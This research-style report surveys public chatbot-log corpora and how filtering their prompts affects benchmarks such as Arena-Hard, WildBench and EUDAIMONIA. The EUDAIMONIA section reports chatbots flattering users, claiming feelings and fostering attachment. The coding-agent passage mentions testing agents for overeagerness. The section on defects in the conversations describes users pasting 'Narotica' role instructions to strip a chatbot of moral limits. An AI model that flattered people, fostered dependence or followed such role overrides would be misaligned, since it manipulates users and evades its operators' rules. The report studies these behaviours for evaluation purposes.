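# Public collections of real chatbot conversations: their quality problems, and whether filtering makes them fit for evaluation

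## The public collections of chatbot conversations and how they are used for evaluation

A chatbot corpus is a published collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The best-known examples are LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each with about a million conversations that people had with language models in 2023 and early 2024. Researchers use these collections to train models, study what people want from chatbots, and evaluate newer models. To evaluate a model, they have it answer a user's message from the collection and then grade the answer. The raw collections include greetings, copied text, requests from automated programs, questions too vague to answer, and sexual or abusive writing. Researchers disagree about how much of this to remove before testing a model.

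Companies that run chatbots have less need of such collections because they can look at their own users' conversations, which outsiders normally cannot see. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, gave three reasons why no large public collection existed before theirs: serving language models to the public costs more than most groups can afford, companies guard their logs from competitors, and people had little reason to talk to open models that were worse than the commercial ones. Both research teams dealt with this by offering free access to chatbots and publishing the conversations.

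### Where the conversations came from

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, ran a free website with 25 language models from April to August 2023. It hosted a demonstration of the open model Vicuna and Chatbot Arena, where a user puts a question to two models and votes for the better answer. Visitors could chat with one model, two anonymous models picked at random, or two models they chose, and the corpus includes all three kinds of conversation. The group regularly published a ranking of the models to keep people coming back. Nobody had to register, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent. The million conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, the closest available figure to a count of users.

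Almost half of those conversations are with a single model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, which is now mostly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues thought the users' messages were valuable on their own, because anyone can have another model answer them. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information and attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool to every message. They deliberately kept the low-quality and repeated material "to reflect the real-world distribution".

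For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for AI demonstrations. Users first had to agree to the collection of their data and then confirm, in a second window, that the researchers could publish it. From April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024, the service logged about 2.7 million turns, each made up of a user message and the chatbot's reply. The researchers joined the turns into conversations by matching their text, IP addresses and browser details. They held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released 1,039,785. GPT-3.5 answered about three quarters of the released conversations. Each comes with a country, a state and a scrambled code for the IP address, so a researcher can guess which conversations belong to the same person. Ai2, the Allen Institute for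 AI, which publishes the corpus, cautions that the service mostly attracted developers and others in IT.

A much larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the record to August 1, 2025. Its models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, according to Potts and Sudhof (2026) in *A paradox of AI fluency*. The name refers to the full version; the standard version holds 3,199,860 conversations and leaves out about 1.54 million classed as toxic. The standard version also contains much of the older corpus. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports 758,979 conversations in common, after setting exact copies aside. The same paper reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90%. That cannot be true of the whole corpus, because roughly a quarter of it comes from the earlier release, which has neither model. The figure may describe only the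 added conversations.

The main new chat corpus from a different team is *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through share links, found through the Internet Archive. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues argue that WildChat's users knew they were being recorded and may have behaved differently, whereas people who share a link decide to do so after the conversation. But this introduces a different selection bias, since people presumably share the conversations they found useful or funny. ShareChat also keeps features that other corpora lose, such as the sources a chatbot cited. About 72% of it comes from ChatGPT.

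| Corpus | Conversations | IP addresses | Mean turns | Mean tokens per user message | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 2.02 | 70 | 65 |
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 2.54 | 296 | 68 |
| WildChat-4.8M (standard version) | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 | 1.61 | 1,993 | 76 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | not available | 4.62 | 135 | 95 |

The first two rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last two from Yan and colleagues. Both teams counted tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, with the same tool. The language counts are less reliable: Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in their own corpus, while Zhao and colleagues, who ignored any language with 100 prompts or fewer, found 65 there. The median conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in WildChat has one turn, so the prompt, meaning the user's first message, is often the user's only message.

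The standard deviation around the mean of 1,993 tokens is about 8,800, so a minority of very long messages must be pulling the mean up, and few people typed anything close to that much. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, also found huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months of WildChat-4.8M. They traced the spikes to large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation or extracting names from a text, and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

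None of these corpora has much to offer on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. Public records of agent use do now exist, though the large ones cover only software development:

- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gather sessions from developers who install a logging tool and publish the results with their code. The corpus keeps growing, and by September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages.
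- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an early version of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had exported to public code repositories, for 20,574 sessions in all.
- Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which shows the logs of its cloud agents publicly. The sessions run from May 2025 to September 2026.

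Richards and colleagues object that SWE-chat over-represents successful sessions, because a developer has to commit the log along with the code. AgentLogs includes failures, but about 99% of its recorded runs come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, and it doesn't cover work in private repositories or on developers' own machines.

### Turning a logged conversation into a test

To test a new model on a logged conversation, a researcher sends it a question the user asked and grades its answer. One user in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, asked what Carthage could have done differently to win the Second Punic War. The researcher discards the logged reply, which came from a model that is probably out of date. If the question came late in a longer conversation, the researcher also sends everything before it, including the old model's replies, and discards everything after it.

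Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, worked this into a full procedure at OpenAI, using the company's production data:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
3. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
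4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
5. Fix the grading instructions, grade every reply, and take the share that shows a given behaviour as the forecast for X.
6. After release, grade real conversations with X in the same way and compare.

In their notation, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the share of replies with behaviour $c$ when X answers conversations recorded with Y. It estimates $r_c(X)$, the share when people talk to X itself. The two can differ because people might have asked X other questions or reacted differently to its earlier answers, and regenerating replies captures neither difference. Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation and add that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. Conversations that involve tools are harder to handle, because if the original chatbot searched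 the web or opened a file, the researcher has to recreate what the tool would have returned.

The procedure also runs on public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They checked every reply for 19 kinds of fault, such as invented facts or sexual content. Anyone with access to a model and a budget for computing could do the same.

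Nobody reads 500,000 replies by hand, so the grading falls to an LLM judge, a language model with instructions for marking prompts or answers. Sheahan and Carroll's judge decides whether a reply shows a particular fault. A judge can also say how good an answer is. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, built a benchmark of 1,024 WildChat tasks and gave the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each one. For an essay request, one question is whether the essay really has more than 1,200 words. The judge then works in either of two ways:

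- It compares two models' answers. A model gets +1 for a much better answer than its opponent's, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and the same amounts with a minus sign for worse ones. Lin and colleagues average the result over three opponents of different strength.
- It grades one answer from 1 to 10. They subtract 5 and double the result, so that a barely acceptable answer gets 0.

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Lin and colleagues change a slight win to a tie when the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. A judge's other biases still affect both the score and an estimated rate.

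*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies the same approach to coding agents, using the openings of real SWE-chat sessions as starting points for tests. Its filters cut 5,851 sessions to 716, for instance by keeping only those with English prompts and code written entirely by the agent. A random draw of 100 from that pool would have taken about 31 from a single repository. The researchers instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, which gave them sessions from 41 repositories. This makes the test more varied, but the sessions no longer appear in the proportions in which developers produced them, which may matter depending on the test's purpose.

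### Ranking models and estimating rates

Some evaluators want to know which of several models is better, while others want to know how often a model will do a certain thing once people use it. WildBench serves the first purpose, and Sheahan and Carroll's method mainly serves the second. Much of the disagreement about filtering arises because a sample can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

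A prompt is useful for ranking models if better models answer it better. The question about Carthage is an example. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave a fuller answer than GPT-3.5, and the user voted for it. Another user of the site typed "How is it going today?" Both models said that they had no feelings and offered to help, and the vote was a tie. Running a thousand prompts like that would cost money and barely change the ranking.

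For a rate, the greeting counts. The rate of a behaviour in use is a weighted average,

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of conversations of kind $k$ and $r_k$ is how often the behaviour occurs in them. Filtering changes the weights. Suppose a model invents facts in 2% of difficult research questions and in 0.1% of everything else, and that difficult research questions are 5% of traffic. The rate in use is then 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. A test made up only of the research questions would give 2%, ten times too much. A rival model with half the error rate on both kinds of question would come out ahead on either sample, so the ranking survives a filter that ruins the rate. It need not always survive. If the rival is better on research questions and worse on everything else, the mix decides which model wins.

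Rate estimation therefore needs a representative sample, in which each kind of conversation appears about as often as in the traffic it stands for. The sample must also be large. Sheahan and Carroll note that a fault with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. The expected number of cases is three, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. WildBench has 1,024 tasks, so the expected number in a test of its size is 0.03, and the test would almost certainly miss the fault.

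Rankings need fewer prompts, but chance affects them too. A confidence interval is the range of scores that would be plausible with a different set of prompts of the same kind. A model that wins 55% of 1,000 comparisons has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 58%. If two models' intervals overlap, the benchmark has not clearly separated them. A benchmark's separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. A benchmark can clearly separate two models and still rank them in the wrong order. Confidence agreement measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how far two benchmarks clearly separate the same pairs and rank them in the same order. Researchers usually compare a benchmark with the public votes on Chatbot Arena, but checking an estimated rate requires production data, which normally means working at the company.

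### Defects in the conversations

The greeting is the simplest kind of defect, and copied templates are another kind. In 2023 a long set of instructions for getting ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney went viral, and Potts and Sudhof found variations of it throughout the early part of WildChat-4.8M. They also found automated requests. One large group of conversations opens with "You are an AI named Zexy" and then describes the AI as chatting in a group on Blockman Go, a gaming platform. The later messages seem to come from several people. Potts and Sudhof's best guess is that someone was running an online bot on the free service.

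Zhao and colleagues give examples from WildChat of vague requests and changes of topic. One user wrote only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Another asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, and in the next message wanted a web page in PHP for splitting a bill. Toxic text includes requests for explicit sexual stories, and some of these requests open with pasted instructions for the chatbot to play "Narotica", a character free of all moral restrictions. Many users pasted the same instructions, so these conversations are also copied templates. The kinds of defect often overlap in this way.

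Researchers find such material in a few standard ways. A heuristic filter applies a simple fixed rule, such as dropping every prompt under ten tokens. Deduplication removes conversations that are identical or nearly identical to others. To catch near-copies, researchers often use embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close the texts are. Lin and colleagues discarded prompts with a similarity above 0.9, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. Prompts that share the same fixed wording form a template family, whether one person or a program sent them.

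Near-copies are not always clearly junk. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a WildChat user who, in more than 30 conversations, asked for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s. The user changed a few details each time. A similarity filter would probably delete most of these conversations, although a real person wanted each story.

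Researchers take four broad views on filtering these conversations for evaluation. Some would keep only demanding prompts, because a benchmark is meant to distinguish between models and easy prompts do little to help. Others would remove the junk but keep tasks such as writing, coding and factual questions in the same proportions as in the original log. A third group would sample the conversations as they are, including greetings, because the accuracy of an estimated rate depends on how closely the sample resembles real traffic. A fourth group thinks the sample itself is wrong, because these corpora come from unusual users in past years and removing conversations cannot supply the missing ones.

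## The case for keeping only prompts that tell models apart

Researchers who favor keeping only demanding prompts accept that this discards most of a log and that the remaining prompts will not resemble ordinary use. Arena, the group behind Chatbot Arena, wrote in its first post about the benchmark Arena-Hard that developers use benchmarks "for model selection, not ground truth certification of performance". A developer with several versions of a model from one training run, for instance, mainly wants to know which to keep.

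Besides wasting money, easy prompts can hide real differences. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which two models differ, and $m$ the better model's average lead on those prompts. Its lead over the whole sample is then $dm$. To be confident that the lead is real, an evaluator needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2s}{dm}\right)^2$$

prompts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the result on a single prompt. Suppose that four fifths of the prompts are easy and that the judge picks a winner on them more or less at random. Then $s$ stays about the same, and the evaluator needs 25 times as many prompts as with a sample of useful ones. If the easy prompts all end in ties, they add no randomness, and the evaluator needs only five times as many. Real logs presumably fall somewhere in between.

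### The 2023 experiment

Zheng and colleagues tried the idea on more than 50,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, for which they also had users' votes. They asked GPT-3.5 to rate each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and factual accuracy. They told it to reserve scores of 8 and above for particularly challenging prompts, and 3 and below for prompts that were too easy or too ambiguous.

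One user had 4,000 apples and 2,500 oranges, planned to buy 4,500 more pieces of fruit, and wanted to end up with equal numbers of each. GPT-3.5 rated this prompt 9. GPT-4 correctly said to buy 1,500 apples and 3,000 oranges, GPT-3.5 got it wrong, and the user voted for GPT-4. Another user typed "what is the meaning of life", which GPT-3.5 rated 2. Both models replied that the answer is subjective, and this user voted for GPT-3.5. It's hard to see how that vote could help determine which model is better.

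Zheng and colleagues then sampled 50 prompts with ratings above 8 and 50 with ratings below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 52% of the top-rated prompts and 22% of the bottom-rated ones. The rest were not all wins for GPT-3.5, since users could also declare a tie. The ratings clearly carried some information, but 50 prompts per group are too few to measure how much, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 48 percentage points.

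In a later version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and GPT-4 to rate the prompts and kept 200 that all three rated 9 or higher. On this set, which they called Arena-Hard-200, commercial models led open ones by more than they did on MT-Bench, a set of questions that researchers wrote by hand.

### How BenchBuilder selects prompts

Several members of the same team went on to build an automatic procedure called BenchBuilder, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Its main product is Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts. They made it as follows:

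1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena.
2. Remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything not in English.
3. Compute an embedding for each prompt and group the prompts with similar embeddings. This produced about 4,000 topic clusters.
4. Have GPT-4-Turbo decide which of seven qualities each prompt has. The number of qualities is the prompt's score.
5. Discard every prompt with a score below 6 and every cluster with a mean score below 5. More than 500 clusters remained.
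6. Choose 250 of these clusters at random and take two prompts from each, making sure that none contains personal information or offensive text.

The table lists the seven qualities, how common each was among 75,000 Arena prompts, and which ones two sample prompts from the paper have. One sample is "Who was the president of the US in 1975". The other describes a 50,000 kg airplane flying at 60 m/s that accelerates at 5 m/s² for 600 metres, and asks for its final velocity and the net force.

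| Quality | Share of Arena prompts | President in 1975 | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: asks for a well-defined output | 57.3% | yes | yes |
| Domain knowledge: tests knowledge of a field | 63.4% | yes | yes |
| Complexity: has several parts or levels | 35.0% | no | yes |
| Problem-solving: needs analysis, not just recall | 34.9% | no | yes |
| Creativity: needs a creative approach | 26.1% | no | no |
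| Technical accuracy: needs a precise, correct answer | 39.0% | yes | yes |
| Real-world application | 87.9% | yes | yes |
| Score | | 4 | 6 |

The question about the president fails, and its cluster would have failed anyway, with a mean score of 3.2. The airplane problem barely passes because its cluster's mean is exactly 5.0. A request for a program that counts faces in each frame of a video has all seven qualities, while "Yo, what up my brother" has none.

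But the airplane problem needs only two formulas from school physics. The final velocity is $\sqrt{60^2 + 2 \times 5 \times 600} \approx 98$ m/s and the force is 250,000 newtons, and any current model should get both right. BenchBuilder scores a prompt's features without checking whether models differ on that prompt. To test the scores, Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and compared three pairs of models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. On average, the stronger model's lead grew with the score. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a prompt that separated them may not separate today's models.

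About half of the 75,000 prompts reached a score of 4, 17.9% reached 6, and only 0.2% reached 7. GPT-3.5 assigned these scores, so the share that passed under GPT-4-Turbo may have been different. Since almost no prompt has all seven qualities, nearly every prompt that passes lacks exactly one. A programming task can pass without calling for creativity, but a request for a poem seldom calls for either technical accuracy or problem-solving, so it will usually score 5 at most and be excluded, however demanding it is. Li and colleagues concede that the seven qualities may favour technical subjects, and they describe the benchmark as mostly "well-defined, technical problem-solving queries".

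GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts agreed with the majority view of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85.6% of the time. Since 85.6% of 200 is not a whole number, the figure presumably refers to the 1,400 individual labels, seven for each prompt. If so, GPT-4-Turbo differed from the majority on about one label per prompt on average, and one label can decide whether a prompt reaches the cut-off. This comparison used no human labels.

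Much of the procedure's appeal is its low cost. Li and colleagues put the cost of scoring 200,000 prompts at about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo, or $45 with the open model Llama 3 70B. They contrast this with GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice science questions that cost more than $120,000 to make because experts wrote them.

### Separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score

To test a model on Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues have an LLM judge compare its answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts. Testing a model costs about $20 in total. The model's score is its estimated win rate against GPT-4.

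For the confidence intervals, they use bootstrapping. They draw verdicts at random from the ones they have, putting each back before drawing the next, and recompute every model's score. After 100 repetitions, the spread of a model's scores gives its interval. Write $I_i$ for the interval of model $i$ and $N$ for the number of model pairs. Separability, the share of pairs without overlap, is then

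$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[I_i \cap I_j = \varnothing\right]$$

For confidence agreement, the reference is the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes. Let $R$ be the set of pairs that the reference clearly separates. Then

$$\text{confidence agreement} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j) \in R} a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the benchmark clearly separates the two models in the same order as the reference, -1 if it clearly separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if their intervals overlap. Li and colleagues' own wording has the average run over all pairs. In that case agreement could never exceed separability, because every pair with overlapping intervals adds 0. Yet they report an agreement of 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto and a separability of 87.4%. Arena's original post averages only over pairs that the reference separates, and that definition fits the published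 numbers.

The pair-rank Brier score treats a benchmark as a forecast. Let $\hat P_{ij}$ be the probability, estimated by bootstrapping, that model $i$ scores lower than model $j$, and let $O_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ really does rank lower on Chatbot Arena and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left(\hat P_{ij} - O_{ij}\right)^2$$

A lower score is better. A benchmark that gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 for that pair, and one that gives it 0.6 adds 0.16. Giving those probabilities to the wrong order adds 0.81 and 0.36, so a confident mistake adds much more than a hesitant one. A benchmark that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

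Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models of April 2024, while MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. But MT-Bench has 160 prompts and is graded differently, so the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap.

### Filtered prompts against random ones

A comparison with random prompts from the same source is more informative. Li and colleagues made this comparison for both Chatbot Arena and WildChat. For WildChat, they used BenchBuilder to reduce 150,000 prompts to about 4,500 in 185 clusters, then took two prompts from each of the best 125 clusters to form Wild-Hard-Auto.

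| Sample | Confidence agreement | Separability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Hard-Auto, 250 prompts | 88.6% | 86.7% | not given |
| WildChat, 250 random prompts | 36.4% | 75.6% | not given |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, 500 prompts | 84.2% | 80.5% | 0.069 |
| Chatbot Arena, 500 random prompts | 57.5% | 74.7% | 0.215 |
| Chatbot Arena, another 500 random prompts | 66.1% | 76.3% | 0.162 |

In the Chatbot Arena comparison, the filtered sets do better than the random samples on every measure. One random sample has a Brier score of 0.215, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Arena-Hard-Auto does worse here than its usual 90.9%, probably because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order. The advantage of filtering also held when a different model, Llama 3 70B, scored the prompts. The resulting benchmark had 86.0% agreement, compared with 55.8% and 58.1% for two random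 samples.

Agreement rises far more than separability, however. The WildChat percentages fit a test of ten models, which form 45 pairs, with Chatbot Arena's votes clearly separating 44 of them. On that reading, Wild-Hard-Auto separated 39 pairs and the random prompts separated 34, so filtering gained only five. But Wild-Hard-Auto put all 39 in the same order as the votes, while the random prompts put 25 in the same order and nine in the opposite one. (25 minus 9 is 16, and 16 out of 44 is 36.4%.)

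This doesn't quite fit the argument that easy prompts add noise. Noise widens the intervals, so it should produce more pairs that the benchmark can't separate and very few that it confidently puts in the wrong order. Nine such pairs out of 34 suggest a systematic cause. Perhaps the judge goes by length or formatting when two answers to an easy prompt differ little in substance. Or perhaps WildChat's ordinary prompts really favour different models from those Arena's voters preferred, in which case the nine reversals need not be mistakes.

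Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters. On the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts, agreement was 90.9% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. Separability stayed above 81% with all three. Replacing the judge can therefore lower agreement about as much as replacing the hard prompts with random ones, and both do so by changing the order of the models. Li and colleagues also told Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they corrected for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

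The random samples are also a limited control because Li and colleagues drew them before any filtering. They presumably contained greetings, vague fragments and other junk, as well as ordinary easy questions. BenchBuilder removes both the junk and the easy questions, and it spreads its choices evenly over topics, which a random draw does not. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping only demanding prompts and how much would come from just removing the junk. A cleaned sample with the users' own mix of tasks, which is roughly what WildBench was designed to be, would have been a better test of the strict filter.

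### Arena-Hard since 2024

A benchmark built to tell one year's models apart tends to lose that ability as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Li and colleagues' original ranking with a win rate of 79.3% against the baseline, a GPT-4 model from 2023. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, now lists a best win rate of 98.11%, apparently for the first version of Arena-Hard. Current models should beat the baseline on almost every prompt, which makes them hard to tell apart.

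Arena-Hard now has a second version. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), it consists of 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. The added set goes some way towards correcting the technical bias of the seven qualities. Xiaomi's *MiMo V2 Flash*, the description of an open model, includes these results on the two sets:

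| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 53.4 | 88.8 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 54.1 | 86.2 |

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports intervals of about 1 to 3 points on either side of a score. If Xiaomi's are similar, the hard prompts do not separate the top three models, and the creative-writing prompts do not separate the top two. All six models date from 2025. Much stronger ones have come out since, so the creative-writing set in particular is probably too easy to separate the best of them.

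Arena-Hard may still be useful for comparing lower-scoring models. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026), three successive versions of the model score 54.1, 58.3 and 60.6 on the hard prompts, which is the kind of comparison the benchmark was meant for. On creative writing they score 86.2, 90.4 and 85.8. Researchers also still use both versions of Arena-Hard to compare methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses the original to test a training method, and *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses version 2 to study creative writing.

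The gap between the best models has also narrowed. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A 22-point lead means that users prefer the stronger model about 53% of the time. An evaluator who drew prompts at random from Arena's traffic would need roughly 1,000 votes to be confident that such a lead exists. Supporters of strict filtering can fairly say that their case is stronger than it was in 2024, provided that someone keeps replacing the prompts.

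### Selecting prompts by the behaviour they provoke

Prompts can tell models apart without being difficult. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied which chatbots encourage users to treat them as human, become attached to them or keep talking for longer than is healthy. They wrote rules for chatbots after consulting psychologists and people who work on safety at AI companies. For example, a chatbot should not flatter the user, claim to have feelings or offer itself as a replacement for human company. They then searched WildChat for opening messages where ChatGPT's reply had broken one of the rules.

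Having a strong model read millions of conversations would have cost too much, so a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did the first rounds of filtering. GPT-4o-mini and then Claude Opus 4.6 checked what was left.

| Stage | Queries left |
|---|---|
| Public WildChat conversations | about 3,200,000 |
| English only, without duplicates | 1,442,077 |
| Casual conversation, according to Qwen3-VL-8B | 560,969 |
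| Casual and with a rule-breaking reply, according to all three models | 1,047 |
| Without near-copies (similarity of 0.85 or more) | 368 |
| After a manual check | 322 |

About one conversation in 10,000 remains after filtering. To get more material, Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite other WildChat messages to make rule violations more likely, and added 647 of the rewritten messages. The finished benchmark has 969 queries and 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply to a particular query breaks a particular rule.

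The benchmark separates models well. Among 26 models, the share of checks that a model fails ranges from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do better than Grok 4.7 on general tests of ability but fail more of these checks (19.2% and 28.6%). Almost half of the 322 real queries are small talk, which BenchBuilder is designed to discard. Whether a prompt is worth keeping evidently depends on what the evaluator wants to compare.

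Selecting prompts by model behaviour has its own biases. To avoid a test that was unfair only to ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answer each query, and turned every rule that at least one of them broke into a check. A newer model could pass these checks despite having a bad habit that the three models lack. The percentages also don't measure how often models would pass or fail in ordinary use.

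Using only opening messages can also change how models rank. Huang and colleagues put together another 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on the opening messages, but 11th and 14th on these conversations. BenchBuilder can't detect such changes in ranking because it drops every conversation with more than one turn.

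Even within the benchmark, the mix of topics affects how the models compare. GPT-5.5 has a clear lead on the real queries, where it fails 25.0% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 fails 33.5%. That lead disappears on the rewritten queries, where GPT-5.5 fails 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 fails 26.5%. Small talk dominates the real queries, while almost half of the rewritten ones are about personal development. Huang and colleagues think that conversations about personal development make it easier for a chatbot to pass as a person, a fault that is far more common in GPT models than in Claude models.

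## The case for removing junk while keeping the users' mix of tasks

The tasks in a benchmark can decide which model comes out ahead. Lin and colleagues give an example from AlpacaEval, an older test with 805 mostly simple tasks. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, tuned with a method called SimPO, scored 44.7% there, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 34.4%. More than half of AlpacaEval's tasks ask for information, and over 20 ask for a recipe. Only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. On WildBench, the large model won overall, leading by about 4 points on creative tasks but by 18 on mathematics and data analysis. Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and the way it prompts its judge.

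WildBench criticizes Arena-Hard because coding and debugging make up over 57% of its tasks. WildBench instead discards nonsense and trivial requests but keeps the users' balance of writing, coding, planning and other tasks.

### From WildChat to 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues built WildBench as follows:

1. Remove messages with fewer than 10 tokens or more than 3,000.
2. Remove conversations with more than five turns, because long ones tend to cover several topics.
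3. Keep only English, and remove toxic conversations, since the benchmark tests ability and not content moderation.
4. Discard messages with an embedding similarity above 0.9.
5. Keep only the last conversation from each device.
6. Have GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus work out what knowledge and reasoning each task requires, and rate its difficulty on a five-point scale. Drop the task if all three call it easy or very easy.
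7. Draw 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, in such a way that each category is about as common as in WildChat.
8. Have people read the tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo's summary of what each user wanted, and remove the nonsensical ones. This left 1,024.

The difficulty filter is much more lenient than BenchBuilder's. A task stays if even one of the three models rates it as medium difficulty, and a demanding request for a story doesn't lose points for having no technically correct answer.

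WildBench also keeps up to four earlier turns as context. In one conversation, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in another sheet. The user complains that the chatbot's formula doesn't work, gets the same formula again, and asks for an alternative. BenchBuilder would have dropped this conversation, and a test that used only the last message would turn a reasonable request into a vague one.

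### Checklists and scores

Lin and colleagues use checklists to address a common objection to such tasks, that nobody can grade them reliably. Two competent judges may disagree about a poem, even if they would agree on whether a spreadsheet formula works. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write the checklist questions for each task, and people review them. For the spreadsheet task, the judge checks whether the new formula finds the right value and would run in Excel or Google Sheets. The judge may also consider things that aren't on the list.

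The judge grades a model's answers one at a time to produce its WB-Score, which costs about $5 and takes ten minutes. The judge also compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B to produce its WB-Reward, which costs three to four times as much.

The direct evidence for checklists is thin. Lin and colleagues measured how closely the WB-Score follows Chatbot Arena's ratings, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation was 0.925 with checklists and 0.905 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance across 14 models. The correction for length raised the WB-Reward's correlation by even less, from 0.973 to 0.976, and Lin and colleagues chose its threshold of 500 characters because that value gave the best match.

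More encouragingly, they found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar results as judges. The choice of judge had mattered much more on Arena-Hard. Giving judges a shared list of questions may reduce the effect of their individual preferences, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

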